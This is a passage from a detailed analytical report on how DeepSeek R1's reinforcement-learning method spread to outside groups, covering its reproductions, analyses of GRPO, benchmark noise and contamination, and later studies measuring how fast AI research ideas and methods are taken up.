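where "clip" keeps ρ within the stated range, D measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy, and β sets the penalty for drifting. With ε at 0.2, for example, a right answer earns no further credit once it has become 1.2 times as likely as before. This prevents a few lucky answers from changing the model too much at once.

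Most of this comes from an older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), which John Schulman and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2017. PPO trains a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to estimate how well the model should do. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves a lot of memory and computation.

### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero mixed languages in its reasoning and was hard to read. DeepSeek therefore trained R1 in four stages, which Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains open models, explained the next day in Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* (2025):

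1. DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand long, readable solutions, including some from R1-Zero that people had cleaned up.
2. It applied reinforcement learning as before, with an extra reward for staying in one language. This lowered scores slightly but made the reasoning easier to follow.
3. It had the resulting model write many answers and kept the good ones. It then retrained the base model on about 600,000 of these reasoning examples and 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions and other tasks.
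4. It finished with another round of reinforcement learning, using fixed rules for problems with checkable answers and learned reward models for everything else.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover R1, argues that learned rewards were feasible at the end of training only because the earlier stages had already made the model's reasoning robust.

In September 2025 DeepSeek published a longer version of the paper in *Nature*, which gave scores for each stage and revised R1-Zero's AIME score to 77.9%. R1 scored only 59.0% after the initial fine-tuning, then 74.0% after reinforcement learning, 78.1% after retraining and 79.8% at the end. On a test of following precise instructions, R1-Zero scored 46.6% and R1 83.3%. So the extra stages mainly made the model pleasant to use, and a group interested only in mathematical reasoning could skip them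 and try the much simpler R1-Zero procedure.

DeepSeek's January paper left out many details of the training. Lambert wrote in Interconnects that the 800,000 examples in stage 3 were the only training set whose size DeepSeek had disclosed, that it had not explained how it scaled the different rewards, and that it had described little of the software for running reinforcement learning at this size. Outsiders worked without many of the settings for eight months, until the version in *Nature* supplied them. These included 16 answers for each question and 10,400 rounds of training for R1-Zero.

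### GRPO was already eleven months old

DeepSeek first published GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* on 5 February 2024. The field recognized its importance 350 days later, when R1 came out on 20 January 2025. The algorithm was public in the meantime, and Qin and colleagues even built their journey-learning models on the base model from the same paper.

The original results help explain why few people paid attention. GRPO raised a small model's score on MATH, a large set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%, a useful but modest gain. DeepSeek was using a learned reward model at the time and capped answers at 1,024 tokens. A year later, Hugging Face found that R1's answers in one dataset averaged about 6,000 tokens. The cap probably left no room for long reasoning to develop, so even a careful reader of the 2024 paper could not have seen the effect that made R1 famous.

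GRPO was also probably not the idea that mattered. Several groups reproduced R1's results with PPO, which had been public for more than seven years. Lambert thought that the rewards and the data were the key and that researchers could swap many of the algorithmic details. If the idea that mattered was reinforcement learning on checkable answers, the Allen Institute for AI had published it with its Tülu 3 models in November 2024, two months before R1. It called the method reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. Lambert, who worked on Tülu 3, noted that his team had normally trained for hundreds of steps, while DeepSeek trained for thousands.

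| What counts as the idea | First published | Time until R1 |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | July 2017 | 7½ years |
| GRPO | 5 February 2024 | 50 weeks |
| Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, by that name | November 2024 | About 2 months |
| Long training of a strong base model with fixed rules alone, shown to match o1 | 20 January 2025 | None |

In January 2025, people recognized the importance of the combination in the last row. Every ingredient was already public, and DeepSeek showed that nothing more elaborate was necessary. GRPO then spread along with the news. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), published that October, attributes GRPO's popularity to its efficiency and to R1's success. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), published in May 2026, still builds on it, with rewards from a rule-based checker much like the one in R1-Zero.

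### Reproductions by reinforcement learning

The quickest groups needed less than a week. The dates and scores below are the ones each project announced.

| Project | Announced | Days after R1 | Starting model | Training problems | Method | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyZero | 24 January 2025 | 4 | Qwen2.5-3B | Computer-generated number puzzles | PPO | None reported |
| SimpleRL | 25 January 2025 | 5 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 8,000 | PPO | 33.3% |
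| DeepScaleR | 10 February 2025 | 21 | DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-weight distilled model | 40,000 | GRPO | 43.1% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 18 February 2025 | 29 | Qwen2.5-32B | 57,000, later 129,000 | PPO | 48.1% (March version) |
| DAPO | 18 March 2025 | 57 | Qwen2.5-32B | 17,000 | Modified GRPO | 50% |

TinyZero, by researchers at Berkeley, used a toy problem to reproduce the behaviour DeepSeek had described. The problem was a number game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For less than $30 of computing, a small model began to check and revise its own attempts.

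Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, came closer to the original experiment with SimpleRL. They trained a 7-billion-weight mathematics model on 8,000 problems with known answers, rewarding it for correct solutions. Its AIME score doubled from 16.7% to 33.3%, but this means only that it solved ten problems instead of five. Its average over five mathematics tests, which is more persuasive evidence, rose from 30.2% to 48.8%. Fine-tuning the same model on worked solutions to the same problems lowered that average to 26.5%.

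Zeng and colleagues also compared their model, SimpleRL, with rStar-Math, in which Microsoft researchers had applied tree search to the same base model. SimpleRL scored 77.2% on MATH-500 and rStar-Math scored 78.4%, but rStar-Math used more than 50 times as much data and a more complicated procedure. This is about as direct a comparison as we have between the approach that outsiders favoured before R1 and the one they adopted afterwards.

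DeepScaleR's 1.5-billion-weight model came within two points of o1-preview, and its developers put the cost of training at about $4,500. But they started with a model that had already learned to imitate R1 and scored 28.8%. The result is therefore as much evidence of the value of DeepSeek's weights as of the value of its recipe.

Results on the Qwen2.5-32B base model are the best test of whether outsiders could repeat DeepSeek's work, because DeepSeek had also applied reinforcement learning to that model and reported 47.0% on AIME. Open-Reasoner-Zero, from the Chinese company StepFun and Tsinghua University, and DAPO, from ByteDance and Tsinghua, both scored slightly higher with the same base model. Outsiders therefore took between eight and ten weeks to match DeepSeek's result. No project in the table attempted the full 671-billion-weight version.

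DAPO also shows how much DeepSeek's omissions mattered. Plain GRPO reached only 30%, and the team needed several changes to reach 50%. For instance, they discarded groups of answers that were all right or all wrong, since the model can't learn from these, and they loosened the upper limit on adjustments so that unusual answers could become more common. A competent, well-funded team with the published formula was therefore still 17 points short of DeepSeek's result until it worked out further details itself.

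Hugging Face described R1's first week as relatively calm, and share prices fell the following Monday, 27 January. By then TinyZero and SimpleRL were both public. A government that noticed R1 because of the stock market would have found that these two outside groups had already shown the method working on small models, and that anyone could download R1 itself.

### Reproductions by distillation

Other groups skipped reinforcement learning and trained models to imitate R1's answers, as DeepSeek had done for its own smaller models. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) surveys this work and is the source of most of the data sizes and several of the scores below.

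| Project | Announced | Starting model | Training examples | Source of the reasoning | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own distilled model | 20 January 2025 | Qwen2.5-32B | 800,000 | R1 | 72.6% |
| OpenThoughts | Data in late January, 32B model on 12 February 2025 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 114,000 | R1 | 66.0% |
| s1 | 31 January 2025 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 1,000 | Google's Gemini, later R1 | 56.7% (with Gemini's reasoning) |
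| LIMO | February 2025 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 817 | People and several models, including R1 | 57.1% |
| Light-R1 | March 2025 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 76,000, then about 3,000 harder ones | R1 | 73.0% |
| AM | March 2025 | Qwen2.5-32B | 1.4 million | R1 | 72.7% |
| Open-R1 | 26 May 2025 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 350,000 | R1 | 52.7% |

Within about two months, at least two groups had matched DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-weight model. Their scores were far higher than the 50% that DAPO achieved by reinforcement learning at the same size. DeepSeek found a similar gap in its own experiments, where distillation scored 72.6% and reinforcement learning 47.0%, and concluded that a small model does better when it is trained to copy a large one. R1's weights were therefore more useful than the recipe to a group that wanted the capability, but a group that hoped to eventually surpass R1 needed the recipe,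 because a distilled model depends on its teacher.

The early results from s1 show that R1 was not essential even as a teacher model. A team based mainly at Stanford first trained s1 on 1,000 answers from one of Google's closed models, and switched to R1's answers only in a later version. R1's advantage was that anyone could run it in bulk, and its licence explicitly allowed them to train on its output.

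The work still required a cluster of high-end chips. Hugging Face first tried to generate answers with R1 on 16 of them, which could handle only eight requests at a time. It then moved to 32 chips, which could handle 32 requests at once. That is a modest cluster for a company but would be out of reach for most hobbyists, who did not need one because Hugging Face published the results.

Much as with GPT-3, each release made the next project easier. The Light-R1 team used DeepScaleR's model to pick out difficult problems, then used R1 to solve them, and many projects drew problems from the same public collection, NuminaMath. This borrowing also makes the scores less reliable. Zhang and colleagues found that, among the datasets they reviewed, only Light-R1's and LIMO's developers had explicitly reported removing test problems from their training data. The Light-R1 team found MATH-500 problems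 in several of the others, including those of OpenThoughts and Open-R1. This casts more doubt on MATH-500 scores than on the AIME scores in the table, but it is a reason not to read much into differences of a few points. It would take controlled experiments to tell whether reinforcement learning taught these models anything new or only brought out what the base models could already do.

### Multiple discovery at SimpleRL and elsewhere

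The table lists SimpleRL as a reproduction, but Zeng and colleagues wrote that they had finished many of their experiments before R1 came out and had "independently converged" on a similar approach, the main difference being that they used PPO. If so, most of their work was a case of multiple discovery, in Cottier's sense, and the five-day gap between R1 and SimpleRL reflects when they decided to publish rather than how fast they could learn from DeepSeek.

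We have only their word for this, and researchers who have just been beaten to a result have a reason to stress how close they were. The timing doesn't settle it either, since TinyZero's developers went from reading about R1 to a working demonstration in four days. But the claim is easy to believe, because others had found much the same thing. Moonshot had also used simple reinforcement learning without tree search for Kimi k1.5, and its paper came out on the same day as R1, so neither company can have copied the other's paper. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, also said publicly that DeepSeek had found ideas similar to those behind o1.

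These discoveries were not fully independent of o1. After September 2024 everyone knew that a model could reason at length and that OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to get there, so they knew where to look. DeepSeek was already working on the problem and had published GRPO seven months before o1, so o1 did not set it on this path, although the announcement may well have encouraged it to go further. DeepSeek credits two of its researchers, Peiyi Wang and Daya Guo, with showing that rewarding only the final result produces long chains of reasoning, but does not say when they did so. If DeepSeek trained R1-Lite with reinforcement learning, as it said, it must have recognized the idea before that model appeared in November. It would then have known for at least two months something that most outsiders were still trying to guess.

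Even if DeepSeek had released R1's weights without a paper, Moonshot's paper would have come out on the same day, and SimpleRL's developers already had their results. Researchers would probably have been slower to trust the simple method without DeepSeek's far more detailed account and an open model known to have been trained with it, but the idea is unlikely to have stayed hidden for long.

### Open-R1 and the "few weeks"

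The attempt to reproduce all of R1 took much longer than the demonstrations. Hugging Face started Open-R1 about a week after R1's release to rebuild the missing training code and data. The project made quick progress on the parts that needed only software. Within another week, it had added GRPO to TRL, Hugging Face's free library for training language models, and had checked DeepSeek's reported MATH-500 scores for six distilled models, matching each to within about three points.

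On 4 February, Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face said that the team would have a first demonstration of the whole process, from the datasets to the final models, "in a few weeks" (Meyer, 2025, *Reliable 'reasoning' AI agents may be just around the corner*). The project would first reproduce DeepSeek's distilled models, then the reinforcement learning behind R1-Zero, and finally all the stages that lead from a base model to R1.

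On 26 May, Hugging Face announced that it had completed the first step, 16 weeks after Tunstall's estimate and 18 weeks after R1. It released 350,000 examples of R1's reasoning in mathematics, coding and science, along with a 7-billion-weight model trained on them. In Hugging Face's own tests, this model scored 52.7% on AIME, compared with 51.3% for DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size. The team had already published a mathematics dataset in February and programming data and models in March. The first step was delayed partly because the team wanted to make every ingredient public and to cover more than mathematics. A group working only for itself could have skipped both.

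Hugging Face does not appear to have announced since then that it completed either of the other two steps. The second had become somewhat less urgent because other groups had by then carried out reinforcement learning on smaller base models. The third would have meant repeating the whole sequence, and Tunstall had pointed out in February that scaling the recipe up to a model as large as V3 might be difficult.

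## Experiments on what the R1 reproductions reproduced

SimpleRL came out five days after R1, while Open-R1 took 18 weeks to finish its first step alone. The quick projects had clearly reproduced only part of DeepSeek's work, and later experiments help establish which part. Some researchers followed the published recipe and measured how many points short they fell. Others measured what the base models could do before any reinforcement learning.

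### What the recipe left out

The best measurements come from *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), by a team at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong. The team applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2.5-32B, the base model on which DeepSeek had reported 47% on AIME 2024. They scored 30% with plain GRPO, then added five changes, each on top of the last, and reached 50%.

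| Change | Problem it addressed | AIME 2024 score | Points added |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain GRPO) | | 30% | |
| Ignore answers that hit the length limit | Sound solutions lost marks for running out of room | 36% | 6 |
| Raise the upper limit on adjustments | The model settled too early on near-identical answers | 38% | 2 |
| Penalise excessive length gradually | Answers still ran too long | 41% | 3 |
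| Give every token equal weight | Rambling in long answers went almost unpunished | 42% | 1 |
| Replace groups that are all right or all wrong | These groups taught the model nothing | 50% | 8 |

The team's second change was to raise GRPO's limit on how much a token's probability can increase in one update from 20% to 28%, while leaving the limit on decreases at 20%. Under the usual 20% limit, a token that the model chooses 1% of the time can rise only to 1.2% in one update. For a token that it chooses 90% of the time, the cap would be 108%, so the limit has no effect. Familiar wording therefore becomes more likely faster than unusual wording does, and the model soon writes much the same answer every time.

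GRPO averages over the tokens within each answer before it averages over the answers, so a token in a 10,000-token answer gets a tenth of the weight of a token in a 1,000-token answer. Weighting all tokens equally added only one point, but it made training steadier.

The last change produced the largest gain. As a model improves, there are more questions it gets right on every attempt, so fewer groups of answers are useful for training. The team therefore kept drawing new questions until every group in the batch contained both right and wrong answers.

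These figures depend on the order in which the team made the changes, since a fix that adds eight points at the end might add fewer at the start. The initial 17-point shortfall is also an imperfect measure of what DeepSeek withheld. The DAPO team used its own 17,000 problems, rewritten so that every answer was a whole number, and DeepSeek may have reached 47% by quite different means. The team had nonetheless closed the gap by 17 March 2025, eight weeks after R1.

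A month later, the Kwaipilot team (2025) at the Chinese video company Kuaishou matched that AIME score. In *SRPO*, the team trained Qwen2.5-32B to 50.0% on AIME and 41.6% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test on which DeepSeek's run had scored 40.2%. It had also struggled with plain GRPO, because every answer earned the same reward in nearly half of its groups. Mixing mathematics and programming from the start held back both, because only the mathematics problems drew out long reasoning. Training on mathematics first raised the AIME score from 40.5% to 44.3%, before the team began filtering out problems that were too easy.

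SRPO's developers had read the DAPO paper and adopted several of its choices, including the equal weighting of tokens, so SRPO is not a fully independent check. It is better evidence of how fast a published fix can spread from one company to another.

DAPO reported needing half as many training steps as DeepSeek, and SRPO reported needing a tenth as many. These claims are hard to compare because each DAPO step is an update based on 512 answers, while each SRPO step used 8,192.

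### What the base models could already do

Nearly all of these projects depended on one family of base models. Zhang and colleagues list 15 outside projects that used reinforcement learning, and all but Xiaomi's MiMo started from a Qwen2.5 model or a descendant of one.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, looked at what such models could do without further training. They put 500 competition questions to six base models. A base model's job is to continue a text, so researchers usually wrap each question in a template that tells the model to answer it. Llama and DeepSeek models needed the template. The Qwen2.5 models answered every question without one, and did better that way. Averaged over five mathematics tests, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored:

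- 0.0% with the template from the R1 paper
- 23.8% after four worked examples
- 26.5% with Qwen's own template
- 38.2% with the bare question

All four scores come from the same weights, so a claimed gain from reinforcement learning depends heavily on how the researchers measured the starting point. SimpleRL started from this model and reported a rise from 30.2% to 48.8% on a similar set of five tests. If the fair starting point was 38.2%, dropping the template alone could have produced about eight of those 18.6 points. This correction is large but rough, because the two groups used different settings. Liu and colleagues suspect that Alibaba pretrained the models on questions joined directly to their answers, which would make them less like true base models.

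They also tested DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model DeepSeek had trained into R1-Zero. Before any reinforcement learning, it already wrote words like "Aha" and "wait" and went back over its work. R1-Zero did this more often, but its answers were not necessarily more accurate when it did.

The same researchers then kept the algorithm fixed and varied the base model. Reinforcement learning barely improved Llama-3.2-3B, but it helped much more after they had pretrained the model further on mathematical text. This is about as direct a test as we have of what Qwen contributed. A group that had R1's recipe but only a weak base model would have had to pretrain that model further on mathematics.

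A small experiment suggests that GRPO can do little by itself. In *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Sagtani and Garg (2026) trained a 3-billion-weight Qwen model to diagnose faults in AI training runs, a task it initially did badly. On problems unlike those in training, 60 steps of GRPO raised its score from 34.0% to 37.0%. Fine-tuning on 1,200 correct answers raised it to 85.5%, and GRPO after that added a third of a percentage point. The experiment used one model, one random seed, synthetic problems and a short run, and its perfect example answers favoured fine-tuning. This evidence is too limited to generalise to large training runs, but the pattern fits the Llama result.

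Liu and colleagues also found a flaw in how the reproductions measured their success. R1-Zero's answers had grown longer during training, and several groups took similar growth as a sign that they had reproduced it. But GRPO divides the penalty for a wrong answer by the answer's length, so longer wrong answers are penalized less per token. Five popular PPO implementations contained the same error, including Hugging Face's TRL and the code behind SimpleRL and Open-Reasoner-Zero, so some of the growth came from this error in shared software. Correcting it made wrong answers much shorter without lowering scores.

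The DAPO team had published its own fix for long answers four days earlier. Neither paper cites the other, so the two teams appear to have independently found the same defect in a public method.

### One attempt or 256

A model that succeeds on one attempt in a hundred has some ability to solve a problem, though a single attempt will usually miss it. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, therefore let models try each problem many times. Their measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If a model writes n answers to a problem and c are right, the estimate is

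pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. Suppose 2 of 256 answers are right. The problem then counts for 0.8% at one attempt and 75% at 128 attempts.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
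| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training nearly tripled the chance of success on the first attempt. But over many attempts, the trained model solved fewer problems than the base model, and the gap grew as training went on. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. A version trained by SimpleRL's developers solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. Yue and colleagues also tested the DAPO model on AIME. It did far better than its base model with few attempts, but worse when both had enough attempts.

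They concluded that current methods make a model more likely to find solutions it could already reach, but don't give it new ones. By contrast, DeepSeek's 7-billion-weight model distilled from R1 beat its base model at every number of attempts, which suggests that distillation had taught it new ways of reasoning.

With hundreds of attempts, a model might also reach a right answer by luck. To check, Yue and colleagues removed the AIME problems that the base model could guess, then read its solutions to the hardest ones it had solved. They judged that five of six had at least one sound solution, leaving out one ambiguous case. Their standard may have been too generous, though, because one of the two solutions they print as correct contains two errors of 100 that cancel out. The model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, then subtracts 805 instead of 905. The programming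 results showed much the same pattern, and they are stronger evidence because a program is very unlikely to pass all its tests by luck.

Yue and colleagues also compared six algorithms, including PPO, GRPO and DAPO. Their single-attempt scores on the 821 problems all fell between 23.8% and 28.1%, whereas the DAPO team gained 20 points by changing GRPO. Yue's comparison used a smaller model, answers of at most 8,192 tokens and only 150 steps, so it may have ended before the problems that DAPO corrects became serious. The choice of algorithm may therefore matter much more in a long run than in a demonstration.

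The DAPO team disagrees about what such training does. It reported that its model hardly ever checked its own reasoning early in training but clearly did so later, and called this an entirely new mode of reasoning. However, the team gave only a couple of examples and did not test whether the base model would also have checked its reasoning in a few hundred attempts.

Later work suggests that the narrowing comes at least partly from GRPO itself. Within each group, the advantages of the right and wrong answers sum to zero. If two of eight answers are right, for example, two advantages of 1.73 balance six of −0.58. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry*, argue that training therefore doesn't directly encourage good solutions the model didn't happen to write. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, they too found that GRPO did worse than the base model at 256 attempts on two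 of three tests. When they cut the weight of right answers to a tenth, the trained model matched the base model, but training could become unstable. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that training on a planned sequence of problems can take a model beyond its base. Yue and colleagues had left open whether much longer training would do so.

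Success at the first attempt is valuable because someone who asks for a proof or a diagnosis usually can't look through 256 answers for the right one. The trained models were more useful than the base model, and small groups could produce them within weeks. But much of the ability those groups brought out was already in the base model, which Alibaba had released four months before R1.

### Training with random rewards

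The most striking evidence for this came in 2025, when Rulin Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B while rewarding its answers at random. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, reports that the model's score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. On this test, a group could therefore have got nearly three-quarters of the gain without checking any answers. With random rewards, Llama and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo2 improved little or got worse. Even for Qwen, the gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025.

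*Checking the Checkers* sets out three competing explanations. The first, which Shao and colleagues favour, is that the limit on adjustments strengthens habits the model already has. The DAPO team's arithmetic shows that the limit restrains rare tokens more than common ones. Even random rewards, which push each answer up as often as down, may therefore shift the model towards its usual way of working. Qwen usually reasons in the style of computer code, which happens to suit mathematics.

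The second explanation is that the model had seen the test problems during training. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues for this after repeating the experiment and finding the same contrast between Qwen and Llama. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the problems, while Llama-3.1-8B could complete only 3.8%. On a fresh test, only correct rewards produced stable gains. The paper also reports that random rewards barely helped the version of the Qwen model that Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions. That result would also fit a simpler explanation, that training on random rewards partly teaches a base model to cope with the template.

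The third explanation is that the effect depends on how strong the model is to begin with. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that contamination doesn't explain its results, because its training problems don't appear among the sources Alibaba listed for Qwen2.5-Math. This defence is weak, because the list may be incomplete and a leaked test matters more than leaked training problems. However, researchers have since seen gains from random rewards in models outside the Qwen family, which contamination of Qwen can't explain.

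*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) treats the effect as a way to find out what a model can already do. In one experiment, the researchers gave OLMo-2 strings of random tokens instead of questions, along with random rewards. The outcome differed sharply depending on whether the string came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. They saw the same pattern in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Their explanation is that the instruction prompts useful behaviour, which some of the random updates happen to reinforce.

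The studies used different models, prompts and limits, so the dispute is not settled. All three explanations still undermine MATH-500 as a test of whether a group had mastered DeepSeek's method. Contamination would also affect the comparison between base models, since some of Qwen's apparent skill would be memorization. The fresh test gives the method some support, because the model improved reliably on it only when the rewards were correct.

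### How much a 30-problem test can show

AIME is also an imperfect test, because with only 30 problems its scores are noisy. If a model had an even chance of solving each problem, its score would vary between runs with a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 30), or about 9 percentage points. The DAPO and SRPO teams both averaged 32 runs, which would reduce this to 1.6 points. Real models' scores vary less, because they solve some problems every time and others never.

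The DAPO team's rise from 30% to 50% is far too large to be this kind of luck. Its 3-point lead over DeepSeek is less than one problem, and the single point from equal weighting could easily be noise. Even with averaging, a different set of 30 problems might favour a different model, and a second training run might turn out differently. The DAPO team warns that seemingly minor changes in data or settings can lead to substantially different results. Ranking the reproductions would require several training runs of each, which few groups paid for.

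The 2024 problems had also been public for months when Alibaba released Qwen2.5. Zhang and colleagues list scores on both the 2024 and 2025 competitions for Light-R1, LIMO, s1 and OpenThoughts, four distilled models with 32 billion weights. All four did worse on the 2025 problems, by 7 to 19 points. Either the newer problems were harder or the models had benefited from seeing the older ones, and we can't tell which from these scores alone. Still, the drop is a reason to treat the 2024 scores as upper estimates.

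### Who had matched R1 itself

The Kuaishou team claimed to have fully reproduced DeepSeek-R1's performance in mathematics and programming, but it compared its results with DeepSeek's smaller run on Qwen2.5-32B. Matching that run was an achievement, though it left outsiders about 30 percentage points behind R1's AIME score of 79.8%.

Distillation brought groups closer to R1's performance. The best AIME 2024 score among the distillation projects in Zhang and colleagues' survey is 76.5%, only one problem short of R1's score. It came from a version of AM with 72 billion weights. But AM's developers trained it largely on R1's answers, so the score is weak evidence of whether they could have done as well without R1.

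Most of the companies that matched R1 with their own models were already working on the problem before R1 appeared. OpenAI and Moonshot had comparable models by the day R1 came out. Alibaba followed about six weeks later, in early March 2025, with QwQ-32B, for which it reported 79.5%. But Alibaba had released a preview of the model the previous November and had made the base model that everyone else was using, so six weeks is a poor guide to how long a newcomer would have needed.

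Matching R1's scores is also easier than repeating its training. Liu and colleagues ran DeepSeek's full-sized base model to study its answers, but none of the reproductions described here put it through the whole training sequence. Doing so would have properly tested whether DeepSeek's full method had spread.

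## Citation speed and the lag of open models

We can't infer how fast ideas usually spread from famous cases like GPT-3 and R1. Two kinds of measure cover many ideas at once. The first, used in studies of publications, is how soon researchers cite a paper or use a named method. The second is capability lag, the time the best open-weight models take to match the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private.

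### Days to 25 citations

In *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied 106,622 papers from 13 leading conferences between 2000 and 2024, divided into five fields. The number of days papers took to collect 25 citations, a threshold the researchers chose because it was close to the median, fell. The number of days to 100 citations, which they measured for the most-cited fifth of papers, also fell.

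| Papers | Period | Milestone | Average at the start | Average at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five fields | 2000–2024 | 25 citations | 1,150 days | 700 days |
| Web and information retrieval | 2000–2024 | 25 citations | 1,000 days | 800 days |
| Most-cited fifth, all fields | 2010–2019 | 100 citations | 1,100 days | 800 days |
| Most-cited fifth, computer vision | 2010–2019 | 100 citations | 1,100 days | 400 days |

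Computer vision papers were the fastest to reach 25 citations, taking about 800 days on average. Li and colleagues plot the distributions for general AI, machine learning and language processing but don't give separate averages. The time to 25 citations fell most steeply between 2010 and 2019, which they attribute to the habit of sharing code and posting papers online before formal publication. They suggest that computer vision moved faster because researchers could check results quickly on standard sets of images. Both explanations are plausible, but Li and colleagues did not test either.

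Some of the fall in citation times probably comes from Li and colleagues counting from publication, which for a conference paper can be months after the preprint. One computer vision paper on their list of the fastest reached 25 citations in one day, which is hardly possible unless people had read it beforehand. As preprints became normal, the measured time would have fallen even if readers were no quicker to take up a paper after first seeing it.

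The same list contains dating errors. It
gives 2017 as the date for both AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that helped set off the deep learning boom, and generative adversarial networks, a 2014 method for producing images. Its figures for the time each took to reach 25 citations, 20 days for AlexNet and 17 for generative adversarial networks, therefore start when both were already famous.

Leaving out papers that haven't reached 25 citations also makes recent years look faster. A paper from 2023 that needs four years to reach 25 isn't in the data yet, whereas an equally slow paper from 2003 is. This matters less for the fall between 2010 and 2019, because those papers have had longer to collect citations.

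Growth in a field can also shorten the time a method takes to collect citations. Suppose one paper in every thousand cites a method. If the field publishes 5,000 papers a year, the method needs five years to collect 25 citations. If the field publishes 20,000, it needs only 15 months, even though the method has reached the same share of researchers. The effect of growth may be smaller than this because new papers also compete for citations, but Li and colleagues do not correct for growth at all.

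The citation counts are also incomplete. Li and colleagues took them from OpenAlex, a free database that treats the preprint, conference and journal versions of a paper as separate records. They report that the transformer paper had 206,819 citations on Google Scholar but 6,466 in OpenAlex, and elsewhere in the study they put its count at 21,210. Missing citations should make the measured times too long. Li and colleagues argue that comparisons between fields are still valid because the problem affects every field.

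### Preprints per hour

*The Pace of Artificial Intelligence Innovations* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2020) defines "innovation speed" as 1 divided by the average time between one AI preprint and the next, so it measures how often preprints are posted rather than how fast ideas spread. Across the study's 116,813 preprints, posted between 1993 and 2019, the average gap in 2019 was 0.262 hours. That gives an innovation speed of 3.8 preprints an hour, 148 times the rate in 1994.

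The intervals between preprints add up to almost the whole year, so innovation speed is in effect the year's 33,396 preprints divided by its 8,760 hours. It measures how much researchers write, regardless of whether anyone reads or copies their work. It is still useful as evidence of how fast the field was growing, since the number of preprints rose roughly tenfold every six years.

Tang and colleagues also measured the time until a preprint received its first citation, which is closer to a measure of spread. The average was about 1.5 years for preprints from 2000 to 2007 and about a year for those from 2008 to 2013. For 2019, it was about 11 weeks (0.22 years) for preprints that had also appeared in a journal or conference and about 6 weeks (0.12 years) for the rest.

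The figure for 2019 is much too low to compare with the others. Tang and colleagues collected their data in February 2020, when preprints from 2019 were between about five weeks and 13 months old, so the average wait for a first citation could not have reached 1.5 years. The averages also leave out preprints with no citations, and about 30% of preprints from earlier years had none after three years. A first citation shows only that one person, possibly the author, mentioned the work.

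### Following named methods

A paper can cite a method without using it. To get closer to measuring actual use, Yao, Ye and colleagues (2020) tracked the names of methods, datasets and performance measures in 122,446 AI papers from 2005 to 2019. *AI Marker-based Large-scale AI Literature Mining* compares these names to the molecular markers biologists use to track a substance.

Graduate students labelled method names in sentences from 1,000 of the papers, and Yao and colleagues trained a program on these labels to find method names in the rest. They searched only the sections on methodology and experiments, because a method named there is more likely to have been used in the research. They then traced each method to its original paper by finding the reference that most often followed its name. In a manual check of 800 methods, the program had found the right paper for 92.5% to 98% of them,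 depending on how often the method had been cited.

Their propagation rate is the average number of datasets on which people had used a year's new methods by the end of that year, the next year or the year after:

propagation rate = (datasets used with each method, added up over all methods) / (number of methods)

If a year produced three methods and people used them on 2, 4 and 12 datasets within the period, that year's rate would be the average, 6. The rate rose over the years, and Yao and colleagues concluded that methods were spreading faster. But one very popular method can raise the average, as the 12 does here, and researchers had far more datasets to choose from in 2019 than in 2005.

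Yao and colleagues illustrate the change with two methods. Large margin nearest neighbour, a 2005 technique for learning which examples resemble one another, first appeared in other papers in 2006. In its first two years of use, it was applied to far fewer datasets and fewer kinds of task than the transformer was in 2018 and 2019. But the transformer's inventors published it in June 2017 and released their code a week later, so other researchers had already had the code for six months when the two-year count began. The transformer was also the most successful design of its decade, so comparing it with an ordinary older method provides little evidence about the typical case.

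The study's clearest dates are for datasets. COCO, a collection of labelled photographs, appeared in 2014 and was in wide use by 2016. PASCAL VOC, an earlier image collection, also took two years to come into wide use, and Weizmann took four. Yao and colleagues conclude that a new dataset generally needs at least two years. All three became standard, so less successful datasets presumably took longer or never came into wide use.

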